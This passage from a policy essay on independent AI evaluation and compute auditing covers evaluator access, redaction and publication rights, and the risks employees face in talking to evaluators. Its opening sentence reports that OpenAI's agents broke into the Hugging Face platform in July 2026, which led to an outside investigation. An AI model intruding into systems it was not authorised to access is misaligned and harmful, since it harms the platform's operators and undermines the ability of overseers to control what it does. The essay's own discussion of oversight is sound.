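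Some evidence supports this last concern. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they also said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

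The companies have reasons to want some control. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports.

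OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to and withhold information to protect security or intellectual property. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

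Employees may also face risks when they communicate with evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October, and that two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

An auditor who receives only an export of the developer's records can report only whether those records agree with each other. To contradict the developer's report with independent evidence, the auditor needs permission to contact cloud companies and electricity suppliers directly. The audit contract should grant this permission from the start, because a developer with something to hide is unlikely to agree to it once a discrepancy has appeared.

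The right to publish should be easier to settle for compute than for model safety, because a finding can give a total or a range without revealing the model's design or training data. Competitors can still learn something about a company's plans from a total, so a regulator might publish only whether the model crossed the threshold. Apollo's terms with OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are a reasonable compromise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how removing evidence affects its conclusions. A compute auditor with the same terms could withhold C's job log and still publish that 9 million GPU-hours remained unexplained.
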